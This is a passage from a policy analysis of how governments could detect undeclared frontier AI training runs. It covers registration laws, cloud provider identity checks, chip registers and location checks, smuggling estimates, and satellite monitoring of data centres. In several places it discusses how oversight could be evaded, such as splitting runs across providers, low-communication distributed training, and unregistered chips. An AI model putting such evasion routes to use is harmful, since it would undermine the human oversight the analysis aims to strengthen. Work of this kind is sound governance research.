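Since August 2025, EU law has required developers to notify the Commission of models above 10^25 FLOP. This is the closest that any law now in force comes to a register of runs, though it is organised by model and does not require anyone to register a cluster. The developer has to supply evidence that the model has reached or will reach the threshold, and then evaluate the model, reduce systemic risks, report serious incidents and keep the model secure.

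American states have focused on the companies. California's SB 53 took effect in January 2026, and Illinois's SB 315 will take effect in 2027, according to Chip Dispatch's *New York Opens AI Safety Registration Portal* (2026). California requires large developers to publish safety frameworks and report serious incidents. It counts compute from later fine-tuning and reinforcement learning, as well as the original run, toward its 10^26 FLOP threshold for models. California does not register developers' runs, and the Illinois law does not appear to create a register of runs or clusters either.

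New York has gone further with its RAISE Act. Governor Kathy Hochul signed the final version, which is closer to the Californian law, on 27 March 2026, according to *New York Finalizes RAISE Act for Frontier AI Models* (2026). IRMI, a publisher on risk and insurance, reports that the act's threshold for a frontier model is 10^26 operations. Companies that develop such models and have annual revenue above $500 million must register by 1 January 2027. The state opened its registration portal on 10 November, according to EconoTimes' *New York Attorney General Creates AI Unit to Enforce RAISE Act* (2026), and a week later the attorney general announced a new unit to enforce the law.

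New York State's *N.Y. General Business Law Section 1428* requires these companies to file their names, addresses and three contacts. A privately held company must also list everyone who owns at least 5% of it, or did in the past five years. Companies renew the filing every two years, or sooner if something important changes, and the state publishes a list of those that have filed. Companies do not have to describe any training run, chip or data centre. A registered company could therefore carry out a secret run without breaking the registration rule, and a new company with little revenue would not have to register at all. The ownership details could still help a regulator work out which of a cloud provider's customers share an owner.

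The penalties are small. A company that fails to file owes $1,000 a day, or $365,000 for a full year, which is less than 0.1% of the revenue of the smallest company covered. For other violations, such as failing to submit required reports, the attorney general can seek up to $1 million for the first violation and $3 million for each later one. Sanders and Casar propose much harsher penalties. Under their bill, people who try to circumvent its bans would face up to 20 years in prison, and companies that do so would be forced to dissolve. They also want a new agency to monitor frontier systems throughout their existence, but their summary of the bill does not mention a register of runs.

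| Law | Registers developers | Registers runs | Registers clusters | Status in December 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| US Executive Order 14110 | Only through reports on runs | Yes, above 10^26 FLOP | Yes, above 10^20 FLOP per second | Revoked in January 2025 |
| EU AI Act | Only through reports on models | Yes, by model, above 10^25 FLOP | No | Duty applies since August 2025 |
| California SB 53 | No | No | No | In force since January 2026 |
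| New York RAISE Act | Yes | No | No | Registration open, duty starts January 2027 |
| Illinois SB 315 | Not known | Apparently not | Apparently not | Takes effect in 2027 |

Since the executive order was revoked, none of these five laws has required anyone to register a cluster, and only the European one requires notice of individual models. The case for declarations depends on data centres filing matching records, which none of the laws requires.

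### Looking for runs that nobody declared

The Joint Research Centre study argues that, to check that no run is missing, a European regulator has to identify everyone with access to enough compute and then make sure that none of them has put a model on the European market without notifying the Commission. The second step suits a law about products, but it would miss an agent that a developer trained in secret and used only inside the company.

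Erben and colleagues suggest finding out who has enough compute for large training runs by checking cloud providers' customers and keeping a map of large clusters and their owners. The regulator could build the map from public announcements, compulsory disclosure, chip sellers' reports of large sales or, as a last resort, its own monitoring. They think this is manageable because few companies have clusters that big. Jurisdiction is a greater obstacle, because about 75% of data centres are outside Europe and the regulator would have to rely on foreign governments or enforce European law abroad. Erben and colleagues suggest that developers could meanwhile volunteer their cloud provider's records as proof that they had complied.

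A regulator could also estimate how much compute went into a finished model from its benchmark scores. Researchers have found that a language model's errors fall fairly predictably as compute increases, and that they can predict benchmark scores from those errors. If a supposedly small model performed like a very large one, the regulator would have reason to ask questions. However, the developer may have found a better training method, and the regulator needs access to the model to test it. Erben and colleagues suggest the method for spot checks. They also recommend protecting employees who report violations, and mention technology that could log activity on the chips but is not yet available.

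They recommend using compute thresholds to pick out the 10 to 20 most advanced models, which means raising the threshold as the leading developers use more compute. This makes sense if the regulator wants to concentrate on the leaders, but it fits a ban on agents poorly, because a model that was dangerous at 10^25 FLOP is still dangerous when other developers use 10^27. A register meant to find restricted agents would need a threshold tied to what the models can do, and treaty proposals with lower thresholds take that approach.

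### Identity checks by cloud providers

"Know your customer" rules require banks to verify who a customer is, who ultimately owns it, and whether its business makes sense. In 2023, Egan and Heim proposed similar rules for AI in *Oversight for Frontier AI through a Know-Your-Customer Scheme for Compute Providers*. American providers would check customers who use more than a set amount of compute, keep records, and report those who pose a high risk. The government would adjust the threshold over time so that the rules didn't affect ordinary customers. Egan and Heim saw an advantage over chip export controls, because a provider can cut off a customer at any time, while a seller can't switch off a chip it has already shipped.

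The 2024 paper by Heim and colleagues proposed a larger role for providers. Besides keeping records, they would help to secure models, verify developers' declarations and, in some cases, enforce the rules by refusing service. Providers already collect names, billing addresses, payment details and IP addresses. For a compute registry, they would also have to find out who owns each customer, because two customers with different names may have the same parent company. Reporting could be triggered by the customer's identity, the amount of compute, or signs that a job is a large training run.

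In January 2024 the US Commerce Department proposed a rule of this kind. It would have required cloud providers to verify the identity of their foreign customers and report those training large models that could assist malicious cyber activity. The department does not appear to have issued a final version, and a year after the proposal Trump revoked the executive order that had called for the reports on AI training.

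Congress has concentrated on keeping American chips out of the reach of rivals. The Remote Access Security Act would let the Commerce Department restrict remote use of chips as it restricts their export. The House passed it in January 2026, but it does not appear to have become law. In June, Representatives Josh Gottheimer and John Moolenaar introduced another bill, the Cloud Security Act. According to IANS's *Cloud bill targets China AI loophole* (2026), it would allow providers to voluntarily report suspected misuse of their services to the department. Gottheimer said companies needed legal clarity to do so. A voluntary system would help honest providers, but a provider that wanted to keep a valuable customer could choose not to report.

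The Commerce Department's Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) acted without waiting for either bill. Its rule on data centres that serve companies based in China and other countries under American arms embargoes took effect on 19 November 2026. BIS (2026) says the rule should stop customers from using data centres in third countries to get around existing restrictions. According to the law firm Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026), anyone exporting advanced chips, or transferring them abroad, needs a licence if they know the chips will go into a data centre that provides a significant amount of compute to companies based in embargoed countries. Data centres that already serve such companies have 90 days to obtain a licence.

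The rule counts anything above 12 million units of "total processing performance" as significant. This measure is a chip's speed in trillions of operations per second multiplied by the bit length of the numbers it processes. An H100 scores about 1,000 × 16, or 16,000, so the threshold is about 750 H100s. At 40% utilisation, that many chips would take almost 13 months to perform 10^25 FLOP. The Commerce Department's limit therefore covers customers who are far from being able to train a leading model quickly.

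This licensing rule doesn't require anyone to declare a training run, and an American customer could rent ten times as many chips without triggering it. But to comply, data centres have to find out where a customer's ultimate parent company is headquartered and add up the compute the customer uses across linked sites. A registry would need both pieces of information about every large customer. The rule also applies to American chips anywhere in the world, which suggests one answer to the European problem of jurisdiction. A government whose companies supply the chips can attach conditions to their use abroad.

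### Splitting a run into pieces

American banks have to report cash transactions above $10,000. A customer who wants to avoid the report might deposit $30,000 as four payments of $7,500. Prosecutors call this structuring, and it is a crime even if the customer earned the money honestly. Banks look for smaller deposits that add up to a reportable sum.

The equivalent for AI is compute structuring, in which a developer splits a large run into jobs that each stay below the reporting threshold. Seferis and Fist set out to show that cloud providers could detect this, mostly with data they already collect. They assume that fewer than ten providers can host leading training runs, that each knows its customers' identities, and that all of them report large jobs to each other or to a central body. Providers only partly meet the last condition today. The reports could use codes in place of customers'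 names.

In the first of the method's two stages, the provider sorts individual jobs by three measurements: total compute, compute per second, and the speed of the connections between machines. It classes a job as training if the customer says so or if all three measurements reach their thresholds, and as potential training if only one or two do. Seferis and Fist set the compute threshold for a single job far below the legal one, for example at 10^24 FLOP where the law requires a declaration at 10^26, so that the provider also detects jobs that are parts of a larger run.

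They argue that a customer can't easily disguise a training job as something else, because a disguise can add activity to the job but can't remove the compute or communication that training requires. If the thresholds are low enough, the job will still exceed them.

In the second stage, software adds up the compute used by a customer's suspicious jobs over different periods. It combines jobs that run one after another, and jobs that run at the same time and exchange large amounts of data. If the total compute or the compute per second is too high, the provider flags the customer for inspection.

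The compute-per-second threshold is meant to make a secret run so slow that its result is out of date, since Seferis and Fist don't think anyone can make such a run impossible. They assume that a developer would want to finish within about 18 months. They would consider the method successful if a developer could stay below the threshold only by taking three years or more. For a run of 10^26 FLOP, this means flagging any customer who uses more than about 2,600 H100s at 40% utilisation. If the law's threshold were 10^25 FLOP, as in Europe, the limit would be about 260 H100s.

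Seferis and Fist have not tested the method on real or simulated jobs. They reason from their assumptions, and they note that public datasets of cloud workloads don't represent leading training runs. Their reasoning is convincing for a single provider that can reliably identify its customers, because a customer gains nothing by dividing the work if the provider adds up everything that customer does.

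The false-alarm rate is a bigger uncertainty. A thousand H100s reach 10^24 FLOP in 29 days, whether they are training a model, forecasting the weather or answering questions from a chatbot's users. A company with a popular chatbot would exceed the threshold all the time. Seferis and Fist accept more false alarms to miss fewer violations, and expect the burden to be tolerable because few companies can afford leading training runs. But many more companies can afford a thousand chips for a month. Nobody has measured how many of them the method would flag, or how much work it would take to clear each one.

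Perhaps fewer than ten companies can host an entire leading training run, but smaller providers can host part of one, so a reporting regime would need reports from them too. Software can add up jobs split across providers only after someone has linked the customers who ran them. Banks face the same difficulty with companies that hide their owners.

Jobs that run at the same time may be detectable from the data they exchange. In small experiments, researchers have trained models of up to a billion weights at separate locations with about 500 times less communication than usual. Seferis and Fist argue that even after a 1,000-fold reduction, the traffic from a leading run would still be visible. The arithmetic supports them. A model with 400 billion weights, at two bytes each, produces an update of 800 gigabytes. If the run has a million steps and the locations exchange an update only once every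 500 steps, each location still sends about 1.6 million gigabytes in total, in regular bursts. Seferis and Fist concede that the method would fail if developers learned to train large models in parts that hardly communicate.

It is also designed for training a leading model from scratch. Seferis and Fist acknowledge that it would miss further training that uses little compute but can remove the safeguards from a published model. It would also miss agent training that started from an exempt predictor, if that training needed little compute.

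### Developers that own their chips

The case for declarations is strongest when one company trains the model and an unrelated company owns the chips. Many leading developers don't have this arrangement. Erben and colleagues note that a provider's records are a less valuable check if the provider and the developer have close ties or are the same company. Google both develops AI models and runs a large cloud business, so the same management would make its declarations as developer and as provider.

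Other developers buy chips for their own use, and no provider bills them. Erben and colleagues mention Meta's announcement that it was acquiring 350,000 H100s. At 40% utilisation, that many chips would perform 10^25 FLOP in about 20 hours and 10^26 in a little over eight days. An operator could leave such a run out of the registry without anyone falsifying an invoice. A verifier would need another independent record to check the operator's declaration against, such as one showing who bought the chips.

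Declarations also work only if the government wants to enforce them. A state that has decided to train a restricted system can exempt its own laboratory from the duty to declare, order its cloud providers to say nothing, and refuse to hand over their records. The American rule on remote access could make it harder for that state to rent chips abroad, but it would not reveal how the state was using chips already on its territory.

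## The case for counting and locating every chip

A chip register would give verifiers an independent record, which they lack when an operator owns its chips. Manufacturers know how many chips they have shipped, so if operators declare fewer, someone has to explain where the rest went.

*What does it take to catch a Chinchilla?* (Shavit, 2023) includes such a register in a plan for enforcing rules on AI training. Chips would keep brief logs of their activity, and inspectors would read the logs of a random sample to find out whether any had been used in a forbidden run. The countries that produce chips would monitor the supply chain and account for every chip. Without supply-chain records, an operator could secretly acquire extra chips and leave them off the list from which inspectors draw their sample.

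### Why chips and not buildings

A verifier could also search for data centres. Scher and Thiergart (2024), two researchers at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), an American non-profit, compare the two approaches in *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development*. They recommend monitoring both chips and data centres, but expect tracking chips to be more reliable.

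Scher and Thiergart argue first that a secret data centre may be hard to detect, and that a small one is presumably even harder because it uses less power. Advances in distributed training, in which distant sites work on the same model, make detection harder still. Six sites with 5,000 H100s each could in principle complete a run of 10^26 FLOP in about 100 days, and none of the six would stand out. Scher and Thiergart expect developers to use a few large data centres as long as large runs are legal, but think that anyone breaking a ban would probably spread the work out. A verifier who monitored buildings would have to find smaller and smaller ones, but the run would still need roughly 30,000 chips in total.

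Chips are also closer than data centres to the activity that the rules restrict. A data centre may hold only bank records, and a map of working data centres would miss AI chips stored in a warehouse. Crawford (2026), in *Where Are the Chips Now?*, relays a Reuters report that about 600,000 of Nvidia's H200 chips were in storage in Hong Kong, awaiting shipment to mainland China. An H200 computes about as fast as an H100, so once installed, those chips could perform 10^26 FLOP in about five days.

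Finally, as Baker also noted, the supply chain is narrow. According to *The Architecture of AI Leadership*, from the Washington think tank CSIS, the Taiwanese company TSMC made more than 90% of the world's advanced semiconductors in 2023. But a manufacturer's records are much less useful if it doesn't know who the real buyer is. CSIS also reports an allegation that the Chinese company Huawei obtained more than 2 million chips from TSMC through front companies. If so, TSMC's records could have named the wrong customer even if they counted every chip.

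These are good arguments for tracking future chips. They are weaker for chips that manufacturers sold before there was a register, because inspectors can't go back and watch the factory make them. Where the sales records are incomplete, searching for buildings may be the only way to find the missing chips.

### From the factory to the scrapyard

The first step in creating a register is to define which chips belong in it. Shavit would include specialised data-centre chips and leave out consumer graphics cards such as Nvidia's RTX 4090, which exchange data with each other more slowly. This would spare private individuals from surveillance, but it would leave a less efficient source of compute unregistered.

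Counting begins with silicon wafers, the discs from which factories cut chips. Suppose a factory processes 10,000 wafers in a quarter, each with room for 60 large AI chips. It could make at most 600,000 chips, but some will be defective. If 70% work, the register should gain 420,000 entries. Inspectors can easily count the wafers, but the proportion of working chips varies, and an error of five percentage points would be 30,000 chips. Inspectors therefore need to see the test results, the destruction of the rejects and the finished products. Chip accounting at this stage has a measurement problem similar to that of a plant handling plutonium.

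Each working chip gets a serial number. Printed numbers are easy to copy, so a stronger register would also use a secret key inside each chip to verify its identity. Each entry should include the chip's model and speed, because a count that treats all chips alike can be badly misleading.

Sales are harder to follow. In an interview for *Should We Track AI Chips?* (Tavenner, 2026), Jacob Feldgoise of Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology (CSET) explained that a chip may pass through a server manufacturer, a distributor and a reseller before it reaches its user, and that every transaction creates an opportunity for smuggling. A register could require both the seller and the buyer to report the serial numbers of the chips sold. If a seller reported shipping 4,000 chips and the buyer confirmed only 3,900, the other 100 would stay registered to the seller until someone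 found them.

Employees used to track shipments by hand. Semiconductor Engineering's *Location Verification Becomes Much Bigger Concern For Chips* describes how they watched a production run, followed the chips to their destination and accounted for every sealed crate. The article calls this method expensive and prone to abuse, and it would be hard to use for millions of chips.

Scher and Thiergart propose that international inspectors count chips when they arrive at a data centre and set up security cameras to make sure none leave. This needs no new technology, so governments could begin immediately if they agreed to let the inspectors in.

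Some chips will break and go back to the manufacturer. The register has to record each return and what happened to the chip, including the serial number of any replacement, because otherwise a chip could be listed as broken while still in use. If 3% of a stock of 2 million chips went for repair in a year, 60,000 would be away from their usual location at some point. An entry should close only when an inspector has watched the chip being destroyed, as in Baker's sketch.

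### What random checks can find

If 1% of the chips on the register are missing, each random draw of a serial number has a 99% chance of landing on a chip that is present. The chance that 300 draws in a row all do so is 0.99^300, or about 5%. So:

chance of finding at least one missing chip = 1 − 0.99^300 ≈ 95%

The number of checks needed hardly depends on the size of the register. Three hundred are enough whether the missing 1% is 1,000 chips out of 100,000 or 100,000 out of 10 million. If a smaller fraction is missing, the number needed is roughly three divided by that fraction.

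But 1% of a large country's chips can do a great deal of training. The table shows how many checks inspectors would need for a 95% chance of finding at least one missing chip in a register of 2 million H100s.

| Missing chips | Share of register | Checks needed | Compute the missing chips could supply in 100 days |
|---|---|---|---|
| 20,000 | 1% | 300 | 7×10^25 FLOP |
| 2,900 | 0.145% | 2,100 | 10^25 FLOP |
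| 290 | 0.0145% | 21,000 | 10^24 FLOP |

Even 21,000 checks a year would be feasible for an agency with a reasonable budget, as the IAEA examines several times that many items. Poor record-keeping may be a bigger obstacle. If one entry in 1,000 is wrong for an innocent reason, inspectors would find about two of these errors in 2,100 checks. If 2,900 chips were also missing, they would find about three of those. They would have to trace all five, because a lost chip and a hidden one look the same on the register. If they treated every mismatch as a violation, they would accuse an honest country with this error rate 88% of the time.

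None of these checks can find a chip that was never registered. If a country registered 2 million chips and left out 50,000, inspectors could examine all 2 million, find every one in its place and still know nothing about the other 50,000.

Auditors check a shop's stock in both directions. They pick items from the list and look for them on the shelves, then pick items from the shelves and look for them on the list. Chip inspectors could do this at any declared data centre, and would have a good chance of finding unlisted chips there if there were many. To find unlisted chips anywhere else, they would need factory records, a tip from someone who knows, or a way to find the building.

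### Locating a chip by signal delay

A verifier can check roughly where a chip is without visiting it. A trusted server sends the chip a message, the chip signs a reply with its secret key, and the server measures how long the exchange took. Signals travel through optical fibre at about 200 km per millisecond, so:

greatest possible distance = round-trip time × 200 km per millisecond ÷ 2

If the reply arrives after 1 millisecond, the chip is within about 100 km. Even if the signal travelled at the speed of light in a vacuum, the limit would be 150 km.

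The check gives a maximum distance because a signal can be delayed but can't travel faster than light. Transformer's *Chip location verification is the new export control battleground* explains that a quick reply therefore rules out a more distant location. Suppose an exporter says a chip is in Singapore, and the chip answers a server there in 2 milliseconds. The chip can't be in Beijing, about 4,500 km away, because a round trip through fibre would take at least 45 milliseconds. A slow reply is harder to interpret, because the chip may be far away or the network may be busy.

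These checks appear cheap. *Location Verification for AI Chips*, a 2024 study from the Institute for AI Policy and Strategy, estimated that a software-only version would cost less than $1 million to set up and maintain for several years. It recommended combining the checks with a central chip registry.

In a fuller assessment published by CSET in 2026, Feldgoise, Kyle Miller and Hanna Dohmen compared five kinds of method: physical inspections, mail-in inspections, video inspections, inventory software and geolocation, which includes signal-delay checks. They asked whether each was verifiable, accurate, secure and repeatable. Only physical inspections and signal-delay checks met all four criteria, and the others all fell short on security.

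The team then simulated more than 10 million scenarios to compare the cost of these two methods. Physical inspections did not detect more diverted chips per dollar than signal-delay checks in any of them. Feldgoise nevertheless told Tavenner that delay checks have serious limitations and recommended inspections as a supplement, especially for following up leads. CSET's measure, detections per dollar, also suits export control better than a treaty. An inspector costs more per diverted chip detected but can notice unregistered chips in the next rack, while a server can contact only chips that are already registered.

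One limitation of delay checks is that chips can't respond while switched off. In *Near-Term Verification Methods for AI Chip Exports*, Avellar notes that the checks reveal little during shipping and warehousing, and suggests adding video and on-site inspections. Presumably none of the 600,000 chips in Hong Kong would have responded. Broken chips don't respond either, so a verifier would have to investigate many innocent cases.

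Scher and Thiergart warn that the location check fails if someone extracts the chip's key, so they would require chips with better protection against tampering. In *GPU Fingerprinting for Location Verification*, Tee and Happel propose identifying each chip by small physical differences in its hardware instead of by a key. Their prototype recognised chips with up to 100% accuracy, but only in small tests.

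For an agreement on training, the most important limitation is probably precision. A circle with a radius of 100 km covers about 31,000 square kilometres, roughly the area of Belgium. That is precise enough for an export regulator to tell whether a chip has reached China, but not for an inspector in China or the United States to tell whether a chip has moved from its declared data centre to an unregistered building across town.

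Tech Policy Press' *Why Tracking the Location of AI Chips Is a Mirage* made a different objection in May 2025. It argued that real-time tracking was not feasible at scale, and that a chip's location means little without context, since a chip in Singapore could be serving an American company or an intermediary with ties to China. CSET's findings and later statements by Nvidia have weakened the feasibility claim. The point about context still holds, so a register would need to list each chip's user as well as its owner and address.

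### The Chip Security Act

Congress may soon require some form of location check. Senator Tom Cotton introduced the Chip Security Act in May 2025 to prevent the smuggling of American chips to China, and the House Foreign Affairs Committee passed a version in March 2026. *Basic Problems With the Chip Security Act* (Rehman, 2026) quotes the main provision, under which the Commerce Department would have to require a "chip security mechanism" within a year of the law taking effect. The requirement would apply to covered advanced chips that companies export or transfer within a foreign country. The department could choose the mechanism, and both on-site audits and signal-delay checks would qualify.

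Rehman, a blogger who disclaims any legal expertise, points out that the bill calls for "periodic" audits but doesn't require them to be random or at short notice. The criticism is fair, because the sampling arithmetic works only if the operator can't prepare for the visit or predict which chips the inspectors will ask for.

The chip industry has questioned whether tracking is possible. In March 2026 the Semiconductor Industry Association, to which Nvidia belongs, called the bill's requirements "new, untested, and potentially infeasible". But Representative Bill Foster, a co-sponsor, told MIT Technology Review that Nvidia's representatives had privately said tracking was feasible, according to Newsroom America's *Nvidia Privately Told Lawmaker Chip Tracking Is Feasible, Despite Industry Group's Doubts* (2026). The representatives put nothing in writing, and Nvidia did not respond to requests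 to confirm Foster's account.

Nvidia has since announced that smaller cloud companies outside the United States must use its Fleet Intelligence software to prove where their chips are, according to Stanciuc's *Nvidia export compliance push aims to ‘protect American technology’* (2026). *Nvidia touts new export control as Huang readies for US Congress hearings* (2026) reports that these companies will also have to verify who uses the chips. Newsroom America's *Nvidia Privately Told Lawmaker Chip Tracking Was Feasible, MIT Technology Review Reports* (2026) says that when Nvidia introduced the software in December 2025, the company would not say whether it could prevent smuggling. If the software works like the inventory software that CSET assessed, it is not secure enough to rely on alone.

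The Chip Security Act is not yet law. It is one of three chip bills that congressional leaders want to attach to the annual defence bill, which Congress has passed every year for more than half a century. Senator Tim Scott, the last lawmaker whose approval they needed, agreed on 3 December 2026 (Faisal, 2026, *US Congress Moves to Ban Blackwell Chip Sales to China*). Even if the act passes, its main provision will not cover chips that stay in the United States, so the act will not produce a full inventory.

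### How many chips smugglers have moved

American export controls provide the best evidence of how many chips can escape a government's notice. The United States has restricted sales of advanced AI chips to China since 2022. *Diversion and resale* (2026), by the research group Epoch AI, gives a median estimate of 660,000 H100-equivalents reaching China despite the restrictions through the end of 2025, with a 90% range of 290,000 to 1.6 million. The median is about 3% of the world's AI compute and a third of China's.

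Epoch AI reached this figure in two ways. It first collected allegations by prosecutors and journalists that a total of about 157,000 chips, or 282,000 H100-equivalents, had left lawful supply chains in 2024 and 2025. It reduced this total to allow for false or exaggerated claims and for chips that never reached China, then increased it to allow for undetected smuggling. The median estimate was 530,000, with a range from 180,000 to 1.6 million.

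Epoch AI then estimated sales on the Chinese grey market by multiplying the number of dealers by the number of chips each one sold. Reporters had found dozens of dealers, some with a few dozen chips and others with thousands. For 2024, Epoch AI assumed there were between 38 and 150 dealers, each generally selling between 204 and 12,000 chips a year. After adding chips that bypassed dealers, it estimated a median of 700,000 chips for the whole period, with a range from 230,000 to 2.3 million.

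The two estimates overlap, which is somewhat reassuring, but both rest on guesses. For the first, Epoch AI assumed that investigators and journalists had detected between 10% and 80% of the smuggling (a footnote gives the upper figure as 60%), most likely about 25%. Nobody has measured the detection rate for chip smuggling, so Epoch AI based this assumption partly on the rates for tax evasion and corporate fraud. The same evidence implies eight times as many smuggled chips at 10% detection as at 80%.

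In one of the largest cases, the Singaporean cloud company Megaspeed had imported at least 136,000 Nvidia chips, but Nvidia found the equivalent of only about 86,000 at Megaspeed's sites, according to reporting that Epoch AI quotes. The gap of about 50,000 chips does not prove that any went to China, and Epoch AI's model allows for the possibility that none did. Still, the gap came to light by comparing import records with a count of the chips on site. Inspectors would make the same kind of comparison, using the records and counts that a chip inventory would collect.

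Tavenner cites an estimate that smugglers moved more than 450,000 advanced AI chips into China in 2024 and 2025. This estimate counts chips, while the 660,000 figure counts H100-equivalents. Epoch AI's median for the same two years is 466,000 chips, many of them faster than an H100. The two chip counts are so close that Tavenner may be citing Epoch AI, so they shouldn't be treated as independent confirmation. Epoch AI compared its results with earlier estimates from the Center for a New American Security (CNAS), a think tank, and ChinaTalk, a publication on Chinese technology, which were somewhat lower but had overlapping ranges. Because ChinaTalk built on the CNAS figures and Epoch AI borrowed part of the CNAS method, the agreement among the three is weaker evidence than it appears.

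*Covert Compute* (Kondi, 2026), a report from the American research organisation C4ADS, identifies three routes by which restricted Nvidia chips are probably still being smuggled into China. It draws on Chinese government records, trade data from South-East Asia and company records.

### What the smuggling means for an opening count

The smuggling estimates show how poorly outsiders could check a country's opening declaration of its chips. Epoch AI's figures imply that China had bought lawfully or produced about 1.2 million H100-equivalents by the end of 2025. Adding the smuggled chips gives a total between 1.5 million and 2.8 million. If China had declared 1.5 million, its declaration might have been complete or might have left out up to 1.3 million.

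Serial numbers could narrow this range considerably. If chipmakers still have the number of every chip they shipped, and every country in the agreement declares the numbers of the chips it holds, inspectors could compare the lists to identify each missing chip and question its last known buyer. Some of the missing chips would turn out to be broken, unrecorded or in a country that had not joined the agreement. Scher and Thiergart note that concentrating AI chips in fewer countries, for example through export controls, reduces the number of governments that have to take part. For chips made in China, inspectors would also need the records of Chinese factories.

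Supporters of an inventory can also reply that the smuggling figures date from a time when only one government was counting. American officials were trying to follow chips into China, where they could not inspect anything and where, as Epoch AI notes, selling the restricted chips is legal. Under a treaty, the Chinese government would be counting too. It could order companies to declare their chips, whatever their origin, and punish those that didn't. Many owners would have little reason to refuse, since they had broken no Chinese law by buying the chips. Beijing can also control large lawful imports. The H200s in Hong Kong were held up partly because it had not approved large-scale imports.

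This reply is convincing for chips that private companies bought for ordinary business, but much less so for chips that a government wants to keep for itself, because then the second government would be falsifying the count. Scher and Thiergart assume that the main threat to an agreement comes from well-resourced states, and a treaty that relied on each state to count its own chips would offer little protection against them. Inspectors would still need the manufacturers' lists and the right to visit undeclared sites.

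Even a government that meant to comply might hesitate to hand over the serial numbers of smuggled chips, because they would let American investigators trace the dealers and companies that supplied them. China has also objected to the American chip bills as a threat to global supply chains (Chow, 2026, *Beijing denounces US chip curbs as threat to global supply chains*). An initial count would probably need an amnesty, under which the United States agreed not to use the declarations to prosecute past smuggling.

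Unregistered chips limit what a register can detect. Shavit acknowledged in 2023 that manufacturers had already sold hundreds of thousands of AI chips, that governments might be unable to locate many of them, and that these missing chips set a minimum size for the runs his system could reliably catch. He expected older chips to matter less as newer ones became faster. That is reasonable for monitoring the largest runs in the world, which will need ever more compute. It helps little if a regime bans agent training above a fixed threshold, because a working H100 that disappeared in 2024 can supply as much compute to a forbidden run as it could when it was new.

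## The case for watching buildings and electricity use

Chips missing from every register still need electricity, and they turn nearly all of it into heat. Someone has to construct or convert a building to house them, supply it with power and cool it. Outsiders can often see this work without the owner's permission.

Declarations, serial numbers and signal-delay checks all require cooperation from an operator, a chipmaker or a government, but satellites can photograph a country whether or not it has signed a treaty. The IAEA already has a team that studies satellite images of nuclear sites, according to *Tracking Hyperscale AI Data Center Growth with Satellite Imagery*, a study by the Federation of American Scientists. The study recommends using satellite images as one of several ways to check compliance with future AI agreements.

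### From chips to megawatts

Scher and Thiergart estimate that 5,000 H100s need about 6 megawatts (MW) of power, roughly as much as 5,500 American homes use. That is 1.2 kilowatts per chip, including its share of the server around it. At that rate, the 29,000 H100s that could complete a run of 10^26 FLOP in 100 days would draw about 35 MW.

The leading developers' sites are far larger. Epoch AI's *AI data centers* compares the power use of the biggest to that of small cities, and reports that the record for a single site has doubled every ten months since mid-2024. The largest go from empty land to operation in under two years. GlobeSt's *A New Map Tracks the Race to Build Massive AI Data Centers* (2026) reports that construction takes from just over one year to about 3.6 years across the sites Epoch AI tracks. A verifier who noticed the land being cleared would usually have a year or more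 to ask questions before any training began.

Epoch AI's *What you need to know about AI data centers* forecasts that American AI data centres will need 20 to 30 gigawatts by late 2027, and equates 30 gigawatts with about 5% of American generating capacity and 2.5% of China's. Few countries can supply that much electricity. But the verifier needs evidence about particular places, because a single site is too small to find in national electricity statistics. A 35 MW cluster would use the equivalent of about 0.006% of American generating capacity.

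### What the outside of a building reveals

Warehouses and factories can look like data centres from above. Epoch AI's *Methodology* uses a combination of three features to tell them apart. Modern AI chips produce so much heat that the cooling equipment usually extends onto the roof or the surrounding ground, where it appears as rows of boxes with fans on top. Data centres also have a line of emergency diesel generators beside the building and a nearby substation that brings in power from the grid.

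A substation also gives a rough idea of how much power a site can draw. At Colossus, the data centre that xAI built in Memphis, the local utility had published a capacity of 150 MW for one new substation. A third substation on the site looked about the same size in satellite images, so FAS inferred that it would also supply about 150 MW. The utility's announcements supported this estimate.

An operator can take less electricity from the grid by generating its own, but generators are also visible. Aerial photographs of Colossus in 2025 showed 35 gas turbines, while xAI had been offered permits for 15. Local people complained, and the company began removing the extra turbines. The photographs came from a flight commissioned to take them, and comparing them with the permits did not require xAI's consent.

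Permits are most useful where local governments publish them. American data centres normally need an air-quality permit for their diesel generators, and the application may give the number of generators, their capacity, the owner's name and the building plans. Orders for large chillers and transformers, customs data on servers, and public tenders may also point to a site before it appears in images. These records provide leads rather than proof, since hospitals and factories also buy chillers and transformers.

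Infrared images could show whether a finished building is in use, because the roof, chillers and substation give off heat when the equipment is running. Epoch AI sometimes uses thermal images from drones. FAS treats thermal imaging from space as a subject for future research, but notes that HotSat-2, a commercial satellite launched in March 2026, can distinguish details as small as 3.5 metres.

Images can also expose false statements. In April 2025, Khazna announced that the steel structures of its planned 100 MW data centre in Ajman, in the United Arab Emirates, were complete. An image from earlier that month shows unfinished foundations, and FAS judges that the steelwork was only nearing completion in August. Khazna may have meant something else by "steel structures", but the images would have given a verifier reason to ask about the discrepancy.

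### How fans become megawatts

To estimate a site's capacity, Epoch AI counts the cooling units and works out how much heat each can remove, judging by its type, its size and its fans. The researchers derived these relationships from the specifications of hundreds of cooling products. They then calculate:

IT power = capacity per cooling unit × number of units ÷ cooling overhead

IT power is the electricity that the computing equipment uses. The cooling overhead allows for heat from sources other than this equipment, such as lighting. The whole site typically needs 1.2 times its IT power at the largest cloud companies and 1.4 times elsewhere.

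At one of Google's buildings in Omaha, Nebraska, the researchers counted seven cooling towers, each with two fans 5.5 metres across. Their model gave a total cooling capacity of 210.5 MW, almost exactly the figure implied by a permit for the building.

Other estimates are less precise. The model's results were between 77% and 118% of the independent figures that Epoch AI had. The researchers had partly tuned the model to those cases, so it may do worse on new ones. They expect 80% of their estimates to be within a factor of 1.4 of the truth, but product specifications suggest that errors of a factor of two are possible. FAS reports that the method gave a range of 200 to 500 MW for Colossus, whose published capacity was 300 MW.

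The larger mistakes come from misidentifying the equipment. Epoch AI once mistook the air-cooled condensers at a Microsoft site in Wisconsin for cooling towers and estimated 1.5 gigawatts, which was impossible for a building of that size. Amazon's standard building has no obvious fans outside, though it can hold tens of thousands of AI chips. Epoch AI expects this design to become less practical as chips produce more heat in less space.

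Combining sources helps in estimating how much power a data center uses. Epoch AI had six estimates of total power for each building at OpenAI's site in Abilene, Texas, based on company reports, cooling equipment and chip numbers. The estimates ranged from 139 to 190 MW, and Epoch AI settled on 147 MW.

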